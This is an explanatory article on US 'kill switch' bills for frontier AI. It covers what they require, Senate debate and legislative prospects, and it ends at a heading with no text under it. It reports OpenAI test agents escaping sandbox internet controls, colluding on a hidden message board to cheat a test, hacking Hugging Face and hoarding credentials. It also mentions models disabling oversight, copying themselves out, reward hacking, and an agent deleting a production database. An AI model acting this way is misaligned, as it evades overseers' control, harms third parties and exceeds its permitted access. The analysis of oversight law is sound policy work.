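# A legal off-switch for advanced AI, and the argument that regulation would help China

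## What is an AI off-switch, and why is Congress debating one?

An AI off-switch is the technical ability to stop an AI model from running, or to stop people from using it. The press and the bills now before Congress call it a "kill switch". *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes two forms it can take: an emergency shutdown under human control, and a permission control that cuts off a system's internet access.

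Members of Congress introduced several bills on AI off-switches in 2026. The best known is H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep an off-switch, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would also have required developers to build in a way to shut their systems down, but the Senate blocked it in September. In early December, Congress still had no clear consensus on which ideas might end up in a final law, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

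The term "kill switch" covers several different acts, and who can perform them varies by model. Both depend on how companies build and run these systems.

### How companies build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains one on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Training adjusts billions of numbers, known as the model weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training then rewards the model for completing tasks. As an indication of the expense, the House bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026), in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*. The finished model is a set of files, and anyone with a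 copy of the weights and enough computers can run it.

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests or carry out tasks. With a hosted model, the user sends a request over a network, and the developer or its cloud partner runs the model in a data center and sends back only the answer, so the weights stay under the company's control. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run them.

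An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act over many steps with little human direction. One model can drive hundreds of agents at once, because each agent is a separate run of the same weights.

Hugging Face, which hosts a large online library of AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in this July. Its staff sent records of the attack to hosted frontier models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers. No outside provider could refuse that use, or refuse it to a criminal with the same model files.

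### Who can physically stop a model

The developer of a hosted model has the most precise control. It can refuse a single request, close an account, disable a feature or take down the whole service.

A cloud provider that rents machines to the developer can switch them off or suspend the developer's account, but this may also take down the developer's other work. A data center operator can cut the power, but that stops every customer in the building, and a model spread over several sites would keep running after the loss of one. The developer can restart the model after any of these steps because its weights remain in storage.

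Once a model's weights are public, nobody can shut down every copy. The developer can take down its download page, and a government can ban companies from offering the model as a service, but copies on private machines will keep working. The developer of a hosted model faces much the same problem if a thief copies the weights.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in that Hugging Face was investigating is the main reason why the subject reached the front pages.

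In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and left off some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. The agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and looked for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Agents ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

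Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems, and disclosed it on 16 July. Its staff could see that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, and they had a log of more than 17,000 events, but they did not know which model the system used. Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) that the company had still not publicly attributed the attack as of 20 July.

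OpenAI discovered the attack separately, after its agents turned back to OpenAI's internal networks between 13 and 19 July. A security alert there on 19 July prompted an investigation, and staff began to stop the test runs. On 20 July they connected the activity to the attack on Hugging Face and informed the company. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. In a 28 July update, it described the second model as an internal research prototype never intended for the public, and said it had since deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access to it.

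Two longer accounts followed on 26 August. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations that study the behavior of AI systems, published a 91-page joint analysis, which is the source of the agent counts. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood, wrote that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Each agent counted is a separate run of a model, and only two models took part in the attack. The counts cover only 7–13 July because OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at that week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

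Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher later found signs that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, but no evidence of a breach at that time. On 27 June, one of OpenAI's own monitoring tools raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff decided that the test did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this episode from the August report. OpenAI repaired the affected system after an outage in early July and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the compromise of Hugging Face began.

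This history complicates the case for a kill-switch law, because OpenAI was able to stop these test runs and did so once its staff understood what was happening. A legal duty to keep an off-switch would probably have changed little in June, but a duty to monitor agents or report warning signs might have led the company to stop them sooner. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made a similar argument to NBC News, Giella reports. He said policymakers should focus on mandatory monitoring because AI systems cannot yet seize computers for themselves and resist being shut down. Supporters of the bills can reply that a company's ability to stop its current models does not guarantee that it can stop the next generation, or that every other developer can stop theirs.

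In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real-world systems during pre-release testing.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The draft text on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything, so the sponsors were already working on an off-switch law when the news broke. The incident better explains the attention the bill received than its origin, although much of the coverage presented the bill as a response to OpenAI's announcement.

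Public opinion has helped keep the subject under discussion. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In an exit poll at the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined AI with data centers, the result doesn't distinguish voters thinking of rogue agents from those thinking of electricity bills.

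### Four things that people call a kill switch

An off-switch can **cut off one user or agent** while the model keeps running for everyone else. Companies already do this when they suspend an account for misuse. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a House bill from Republican Mike Lawler of New York and Democrat Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, addresses this kind of shutoff. It would direct the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for identifying agents, monitoring them and revoking their access.

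**Stopping inference for everyone** means that no copy of the model runs, for customers or for the developer's own staff. OpenAI came close to this with its research prototype after the July incident. The weights still exist in encrypted form, so the company could in principle bring the model back.

**Removing a model from the market** ends customers' access, but the developer may continue to run the model internally. Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all users for part of June. A withdrawal would have done very little about the Hugging Face attack, because the model mainly responsible had never been on sale.

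**Halting training** prevents a new model from being created or an existing one from becoming more capable, but leaves finished models in use. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training runs after July. A group called Irreplaceable wants the government to halt all frontier AI development, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has proposed permanently banning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. A requirement to keep an off-switch is far less restrictive, because a company could comply and still train new models.

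### The ability to stop a model and the power to order it

A company can have the technical ability to stop its model without the government having the legal power to make it do so, and the reverse is also possible. OpenAI itself decided to stop its agents in July. A government could issue a valid order to stop an open-weight model, but there might be nobody able to carry out the order in full.

A company may also be unable to shut off access as selectively as an order requires. When the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to the two Anthropic models in June, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

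The House bill would require companies to maintain the means to suspend accounts, cut off users' access and shut a system down completely. It would also give the Department of Homeland Security emergency authority to order such steps. Brendan Steinhauser heads the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill. In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, he says no law now guarantees that the largest developers can shut a system down.

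A person could support the bill's requirement that developers keep an off-switch but oppose giving officials the power to order its use. The requirement mainly means some engineering work for the developer. The power to order a shutdown would give officials control over a product that hospitals, banks or other businesses may have come to depend on. It also raises questions that the engineering requirement does not, about what evidence officials would need, how an order could be appealed, and how the power might be abused.

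### How a bill moves through Congress

A sponsor introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, and that chamber refers it to the committee responsible for the subject. The committee may hold hearings, amend the text in a session called a markup, and send the result to the full chamber. It may also do nothing, and most bills go no further. H.R. 9917 was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

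The next stage is a floor vote by the whole chamber. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills get one. In the Senate, opponents can prolong debate on most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it, and a bill may face several votes along the way. On 9 November, for example, senators voted 73 to 25 to move a bill on energy permitting and data centers only as far as the amendment stage. Senators can skip these steps by asking for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects.

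Both chambers must approve the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign it or veto it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress. They could need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override President Trump, who said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority.

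In the lame-duck session, between an election and the start of the new Congress, outgoing members still vote. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced. Lieu said on 9 November that his bill could still pass in the lame-duck session. With so few weeks left, members often try to attach a measure to legislation that Congress is bound to pass, as supporters of tighter limits on chip exports have been doing with the annual defense bill. If Lieu has to start again in January, he will be in a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on 18 November, and their leadership will by then control the House agenda.

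## What would the House's AI Kill Switch Act require?

Lieu's 15-page draft of H.R. 9917 would add one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, the law that created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It would require large AI companies to keep an off-switch and report serious incidents. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect computer networks and infrastructure, would write the detailed rules and run the process.

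Press reports and some of the sponsors' summaries describe powers and duties that are not in the bill's text. These differences would matter most in an emergency, when lawyers on both sides would read the wording closely.

### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill applies to a "covered technology", an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at the prices American cloud providers charge. DHS would work out the price. Because the threshold is a dollar amount and not a number of calculations, a developer could train a more powerful model before reaching it if cloud computing became cheaper. It is unclear whether the total includes failed experiments and later rounds of training, or only the main training run.

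A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions. It must operate a covered system or a product that incorporates one. It must offer the technology to outsiders through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. And it must have earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology alone in the previous calendar year. Anyone who runs or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

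The definition depends on who operates the system, although the sponsors talk about developers. A software firm that builds a popular product on a rented model could meet the definition, even though it can switch off only its own product. A developer that publishes its model's weights and runs no service might not meet it, because a download page is hard to classify as a hosted service.

The revenue test also has a gap. It counts revenue from "such technology", which could mean one particular model. On that reading, a model released in March would have no revenue from the previous year, so it would be exempt until at least the following January, even if its developer had made billions from earlier models. Counting all of a company's frontier systems together makes more sense, but a new company whose first model succeeded within months would still be exempt for the rest of that year.

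CISA could fix some of this. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year afterwards, it would have to update both definitions by rule. It would consider the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the systems, how companies make the weights available, and the need to cover firms that could advance AI in areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The agency could therefore change either the $100 million or the $500 million figure without another vote in Congress.

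That is a demanding job for CISA right now. The agency has had no Senate-confirmed leader since early 2025 and lost staff in last year's cuts, according to Hindustan Times' *Markwayne Mullin to testify before House over flight disruptions*.

### What a company would have to be able to do

CISA would have the same 90 days to write a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, shut the system down, and suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. The bill does not define how shutting a system down differs from stopping its inference, so the rule would have to.

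The power to suspend individual accounts has the lowest threshold. Either DHS or the company could identify an account as a risk, and the risk could be as minor as a breach of the company's terms of service. But the company would only need to be able to suspend the account, and DHS could not make it do so without an emergency order.

The same is true of the other three abilities. The bill does not require companies to test the off-switch, or to use it on their own initiative, however dangerous the situation. CISA could investigate and issue subpoenas at any time, but the only check it must make is whether a company has complied with an order. The agency's voluntary standards for shutting systems down are due 180 days after enactment, three months later than the binding rule they would help companies follow.

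Much of the publicity for the bill has stressed its milder options. Lieu's office says in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill would require developers to be able to throttle, or slow down, their systems. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that companies would have to be able to reduce a system's computing power and disable individual capabilities.

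The bill requires CISA only to *consider* mandating graduated measures, such as slowing inference, limiting users' access, cutting the computing power a system receives, disabling a capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. CISA must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power or water systems. CISA could still write a rule that requires only the four basic abilities. A company might then have no way to slow a model down, which would leave DHS with fewer alternatives to a full stop.

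Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so the deadline would have given it until 4 August to tell DHS, two weeks after it told the public. That may suit a careful written account, but it is too long for an urgent warning. Moran introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in June, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

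### What counts as a covered incident

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident. It excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or "other structured testing", and defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment.

Only one of the four requires actual harm. The system's conduct must kill at least 10 people or cause at least $100 million in economic damage, and a developer or operator must not have intended that conduct. This could cover misuse as well as malfunction. If a criminal used a hosted model to disable a hospital network and patients died, the developer would not have intended what its model did. The bill gives no method for calculating economic damage, and an official who had to decide within hours might not have a reliable figure.

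Interference with a lawful instruction to shut down a system also counts, even if no one is hurt. The text doesn't specify that the interference must come from the AI system, so it might also count if an employee refused to carry out the instruction or a hacker blocked it.

So does concealment, when a system hides a capability, an intention or an action from the software that monitors it or can shut it down. Investigators can check an action against the records, but an intention is much harder to establish because officials would have to infer it from the system's behavior or written reasoning.

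The broadest category is the "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples:

- The system disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or another "high-stakes context".
- It changes its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission.
- It subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

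The word "including" introduces these examples, so they do not limit the definition. Read literally, any unintended goal will do, however trivial.

Lieu (2026), in the August op-ed *AI is already too powerful*, describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April after deciding by itself to fix a login problem. If that agent ran on a covered system, DHS could plausibly call the episode a loss of control, but few people would want the department to shut down a model with millions of users in response. The bill protects against this by requiring any order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and the Secretary does not have to issue one.

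The reporting duty has no such protection, because companies would have to report every covered incident. OpenAI acknowledges that current frontier models engage in reward hacking, in which an agent completes a task in an unintended way to get a better score. If customers' agents take similar shortcuts and each one counts as an unintended goal, CISA could receive far more reports than it could read. Roll Call reported that CISA would decide which incidents the law covers, but under the bill's text the agency could redefine only which companies and systems are covered. It could issue guidance on incidents, but only Congress could change the definition.

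### An incident must already have occurred

DHS can issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Even a credible warning is not enough. If researchers showed that a hosted model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but nobody had yet used it to do so, none of the four categories would apply.

Supporters of the bill often describe its emergency power in terms of risk. Lieu writes of a power to stop a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, the announcement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes the group's president on systems that pose "serious risks", but then correctly explains that an order would follow a serious incident that has occurred. The drafters evidently could have extended the emergency power to risks, because the graduated measures that CISA must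 consider are meant for cases where there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. They did not use that language for the emergency power.

The rival FRONTIER Act would instead let the commerce secretary restrict or suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill is from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

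The categories that require no harm partly make up for this. If engineers caught a model hiding its actions from a monitor, DHS could step in before anyone was hurt. DHS could therefore act earlier against a system that disobeys its developer than against an obedient system used by someone dangerous.

### How an order would run

Suppose the bill were already law, and a developer's engineers discovered that a hosted model had disabled its monitoring software while serving customers.

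The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would first have to determine that this was a covered incident. The Secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The bill sets no standard of proof, and the company has no right to a hearing beforehand. The current Secretary is Markwayne Mullin, a former Republican senator from Oklahoma.

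Suppose that at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, the Secretary orders the developer to stop inference. The Secretary could have ordered something else, because the bill says only that an order "may include" the four basic abilities. DHS might argue that this wording also allows an order to halt a training run, though none of the four abilities concerns training.

The developer must then, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of how the system was operating), notify operators and users, where practicable, of the order and how it might affect them, and confirm to DHS that it has complied. Preserving the weights and telemetry keeps the evidence intact and allows the model to return if DHS lifts the order. The bill does not require notice before the model stops, so a hospital or bank could learn of the order when the service fails.

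DHS must verify this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. It must also send Congress a report that names the company and describes the determination and the actions DHS ordered. The bill sets no deadline for either.

The developer has 48 hours from the order, until noon on Wednesday 3 March, to ask the Secretary to reconsider. Filing a petition does not suspend the order, so the model remains off. If the developer files right at the deadline, the Secretary has five days, until Monday 8 March, to decide, and the petition counts as refused if the Secretary has not responded by then.

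The developer also has 60 days from the order, until 30 April, to challenge it in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. The bill doesn't require it to petition the Secretary first, so it could file on the first day. The court has no deadline for a ruling. The order has no expiry date, and the bill has no procedure for lifting it once the company has fixed the problem.

### What disobedience would cost

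A company that breaks the bill's general requirements, for example by failing to maintain an off-switch or report an incident, would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. The maximum for violating the emergency provisions would be $20 million a day. DHS would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either penalty. In setting the amount, DHS would consider the gravity of the violation, the company's culpability and record, its efforts to comply, and whether it came forward voluntarily.

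How much this hurts a company depends on its size. The table compares a firm that just meets the $500 million revenue test with one that earns $47 billion a year, assuming revenue arrives evenly over 365 days.

| Annual revenue from AI | Average revenue per day | Maximum general penalty ($2 million a day) | Maximum penalty for defying an order ($20 million a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.37 million | 146% of daily revenue | About 15 times daily revenue |
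| $47 billion | $128.8 million | 1.6% of daily revenue | 15.5% of daily revenue |

The smaller firm could not survive the higher penalty for long. It would lose $1.37 million a day by obeying a complete shutdown order and up to $20 million a day by defying it.

The larger firm, by contrast, would lose nearly $129 million a day by obeying an order to stop all of its AI services, while the fine for continuing would be less than a sixth of that. An order against one model would cost it less, but if that model brought in more than about 16% of the firm's revenue, defying the order would still be cheaper on these figures alone.

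For the biggest developers, a court order is probably a stronger threat than the fine. DHS can refer a case to the attorney general, who can ask a federal court for relief when a violation has happened or is about to happen. A judge could order the company to comply, and few executives would risk contempt of court to protect revenue. But a court case takes time, and an emergency order is only useful if the company acts quickly. Congress could strengthen the incentive to obey by setting the maximum penalty as a share of revenue.

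A clause on minor violations creates another weakness. A company escapes liability for a "de minimis" violation if it corrects the violation within 30 days of discovery. The same grace period applies to "a technical defect that results in a violation", and the text does not require the defect to be small. An off-switch that fails during an emergency has a technical defect, so on a literal reading the company could have 30 days to repair it without penalty while the model kept running. A court might reject that reading as contrary to the law's purpose, but a few extra words in the text would remove the doubt.

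### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

According to Lieu's office, the bill addresses the problems caused by two recent incidents: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, and the discovery in June that Anthropic's models had powerful hacking abilities. However, the bill's text doesn't fit either incident well.

The exclusion for testing is the biggest obstacle to applying the law to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the attack occurred during "routine testing" of its models' cyber capabilities. Its lawyers could argue that the evaluation was structured and still running when the agents reached Hugging Face. They could add that "other structured testing" must mean something beyond red-teaming, so it need not take place in a controlled environment. Anadolu similarly called the attack a warning about what such systems could do, not necessarily an event that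 would have activated the law.

OpenAI could also argue that the bill would not cover the research model behind most of the attack, because that model had no outside users. The bill defines a covered entity as one that makes "such technology" available to third parties, and Broadband Breakfast reads this as covering only systems offered to others. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller role in the attack. Its agents reproduced one exploit and copied some private test data into a public dataset. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, even GPT-5.6 Sol might have fallen outside the bill, because OpenAI earned nothing from it in 2025.

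DHS could reasonably answer that the exclusion applies to incidents that occur within testing, and that the agents had left the controlled environment that makes red-teaming safe when they broke into Hugging Face's production servers, which were not part of OpenAI's test. On outside access, DHS could point out that the definition of a covered technology mentions only the cost of computing power. OpenAI would be a covered entity because of the products it sells, and on this view the law would cover every system it owns above the $100 million threshold, including those it doesn't release. OpenAI says the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would probably have met that threshold.

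DHS would still have to show that the attack fell into one of the four categories. Nobody died, and it would be difficult to value the stolen data and code at $100 million. Loss of control fits better, but it requires an unintended *goal*. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' actions were unintended byproducts of attempts to solve the test, so the agents may have pursued the goal they were given by means that nobody had approved.

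OpenAI's account also contains evidence for the opposite view. The company found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group, a goal no one had set them. Some of the bill's examples of loss of control, such as subverting a monitoring mechanism, also describe methods more than goals, which suggests that the drafters wanted to include both.

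The reading that favors DHS is more sensible, since otherwise a company could avoid the law during any attack that began as a test. But that reading is too uncertain to rely on in an emergency, and a company facing a costly order would have good reason to challenge it. The sponsors wrote their draft before there was any public news of the attack, which may explain the poor fit.

The same problem applies to the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, which Lieu notes also happened during testing. But the exclusion is useful because developers deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests, and they would have a reason to test less if every result counted as a reportable incident. Congress could keep the exclusion but limit it to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

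The June case fits the bill's terms less well. The Commerce Department imposed its restrictions after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of an Anthropic model, Fable 5. No model had pursued a goal of its own, hidden anything or caused deaths or large losses. On those facts, no covered incident had occurred, and DHS could not have issued an order. The government would probably have used export law again, which is the kind of improvisation that Lieu wants to end.

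### The sponsors' case and the bill's supporters

Lieu argues that an off-switch for AI would follow existing practice, since factories, subways and power grids have emergency stops, and federal agencies take contaminated food, hazardous toys and defective cars off the market. He says the June episode showed that Washington had no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He also says the government should work out a procedure before an emergency, not during one.

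The argument about procedure is strong, even for people who think the present draft needs work. The comparison with product recalls supports a wider power than the bill grants. A regulator can recall a car for defective brakes before any crash, whereas DHS would need a covered incident to act. Lieu also describes a response that restricts a model first and shuts it down only if milder measures would not be enough. The bill requires a proportionate order, but it does not require DHS to try them first.

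Moran, the Republican sponsor, presents the bill as compatible with rapid progress, saying that AI should keep advancing and that people should keep the ability to control it. In a statement from Lieu's office, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, predicts that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers from those who can't. If he is right, many companies would build good off-switches without a law, and the bill would mainly affect those that skimp on safety.

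The other endorsements in that announcement come from Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute. These groups all campaign on the dangers of advanced AI, and the announcement lists no AI developer as a supporter. ControlAI's US executive director, Connor Leahy, calls the bill a step in the right direction but says more is needed to address the risk of human extinction. Chaudhry cites controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The bill would count such behavior only if it happened outside a test. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* asks people to lobby their representatives for the bill.

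Lieu often cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down AI systems. His office describes the question as being about companies' ability to shut down their own systems, so the poll is weaker evidence of support for the more contentious half of the bill, which would let DHS order a shutdown.

According to Politico, Reuters reported the day before the bill's introduction that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. Foreign governments had grown uneasy after the White House abruptly restricted new models. An order under H.R. 9917 could cut off users in other countries too, and the bill does not require DHS to consult or warn their governments.

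### Where the bill stands

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu has been calling since at least 6 August for a vote by the end of the year. He told CNBC that day that unauthorised hacks by advanced models had made the matter urgent, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), and he repeated the call after the November elections.

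In November, Republicans on the committee introduced four milder bills on AI and cybersecurity, described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The AI INSIGHT Act would help federal agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, limit what those agents can reach, and shut them off if necessary. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, with no power to regulate. Another bill would set up a pilot program to bring AI specialists into CISA, and the agency would need them if Congress gave it the work in H.R. 9917. None of the four bills, as described, would let DHS order a private developer to stop a model.

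Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, WLRN reported. Eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte said then that the pieces of his AI package could be combined into a single bill for a floor vote in December. Lieu could try to add his proposal to that bill. But the FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to the Commerce Department, so the sponsors would have to decide which department would be in charge.

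The bill therefore looks unlikely to pass before 3 January. In the next Congress, H.R. 9917 may become part of a larger bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu is drafting one on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would set a federal minimum and let states be stricter. H.R. 9917 leaves state AI laws alone, but it would shield the information that companies give DHS from state open-records laws. Crowell & Moring say mandatory kill switches have bipartisan support, but they warn that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If Lieu has to reintroduce the bill in January, he can revise it first, ideally starting with the exclusion for testing.

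## How do the Senate bill and other off-switch proposals differ from it?

The House bill would require an off-switch and let the government order its use, while Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would only require the switch. Other proposals differ in what the switch would shut down. California legislators wanted it to cover training runs, British MPs wanted one for data centers, and the Stop Rogue AI Act would help organisations cut off individual agents on their own networks.

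### What Kennedy's bill would require

Kennedy told the Senate that his bill would require any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The company, not the federal government, would decide when to use the switch. Giella says the bill would require that humans be able to shut the system down in an emergency.

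The bill would suit people who want developers to have an off-switch but don't trust officials with it. But nobody could force a reluctant company to use the switch. A developer that loses revenue every hour its model is off has a reason to wait for more evidence, and its staff can misjudge a warning in good faith, as OpenAI's on-call team arguably did on 27 June.

If the bill's text follows Kennedy's description, the word "sell" would limit it to models that are sold. OpenAI would have had no duty to build a switch for the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because the prototype was never on sale. A developer that gives its model weights away might also be exempt. A Chinese company selling a model to American customers would have the same duty as an American one.

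Accounts differ on how many models the bill covers. Kennedy spoke of "advanced" models. Giella refers to AI developers in general, and The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'* describes mechanisms that would let AI labs shut down any agents that got out of control. If the bill has a threshold like the House bill's $100 million of computing power, it would affect perhaps a dozen companies, but if it has none, a start-up with a customer-service chatbot might have to comply.

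It is also unclear whether the switch must stop a whole model or only its agents, and whether slowing the agents would be enough. An earlier New York Sun article, *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own 'Kill Switch'*, mentions mechanisms that either slow or halt agents. The penalty for ignoring the duty is uncertain too. Without a penalty, the bill would do little about the developers that most need it, since careful companies already have ways to stop their models.

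### The exchange on the Senate floor

Kennedy asked for unanimous consent on Wednesday 16 September. He told the Senate that humans must keep the ability to shut down an AI system that becomes uncontrollable. His worst case involved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors until people can no longer control them. He said he wanted to balance innovation and public safety.

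Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He warned that an open-ended mandate could reach AI throughout the economy, including search engines and medical applications, and asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?"

Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, arguing that another congressional study could delay action further. The New York Sun reports that he conceded his bill was imperfect but said lawmakers would never deal with the issue without it.

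Paul's objection meant that the Senate never voted on the bill, so the result is weak evidence of how many senators support the idea. Kennedy said there was "no appetite" among his fellow Senate Republicans to do anything, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

Paul defended his objection the next day. He said it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor, and that Congress should first hear from people in the industry and debate how to regulate it. He had a good point about procedure, because unanimous consent would have skipped the hearing and markup where senators could have asked what "advanced" means. Such questions matter more in a bill that gives companies a new legal duty than in a routine one.

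Paul's proposal for a study committee is harder to defend. Fox News reports that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, met lawmakers and technology executives three years ago to outline a plan for AI, and that Congress has since passed no limits on AI development. Kennedy had some reason to expect that another study would also produce no limits. An ordinary committee hearing with a deadline for a markup would have addressed Paul's procedural complaint without delaying the bill indefinitely.

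Kennedy can reintroduce the bill in January, when the Senate's makeup will be more favorable. If every Democrat supported it, ending debate would require at most four Republican votes, including his own.

### Would an off-switch law reach ordinary software?

Paul's objection could be right about Kennedy's bill, depending on how it defines an advanced model. If the bill leaves the term undefined, courts or regulators would have to decide which models qualify, and a cautious company would assume that its products were covered. A definition based on computing power or cost would remove most of the problem. The House bill had included one since July, so writing a definition did not require a long study.

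The objection is much weaker against the House bill. A doctor's practice that uses AI to check prescriptions would not have to build an off-switch, because it doesn't earn $500 million a year from the technology. Most companies that sell such software to doctors wouldn't have to either. A large search company that uses a frontier model to write its answers could be covered, but it would presumably need to be able to switch off only the model, not the ordinary list of links.

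Doctors could still be affected. If their prescription software runs on a frontier model and DHS orders the developer to stop that model, the software may stop working too. The House bill requires CISA to consider backups for dependent services but does not guarantee them. Paul's example is therefore a better argument about the effects of using an off-switch than about the burden of building one. It also applies to Kennedy's bill, since a shutdown chosen by the developer would interrupt the same software.

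### California's "full shutdown" duty

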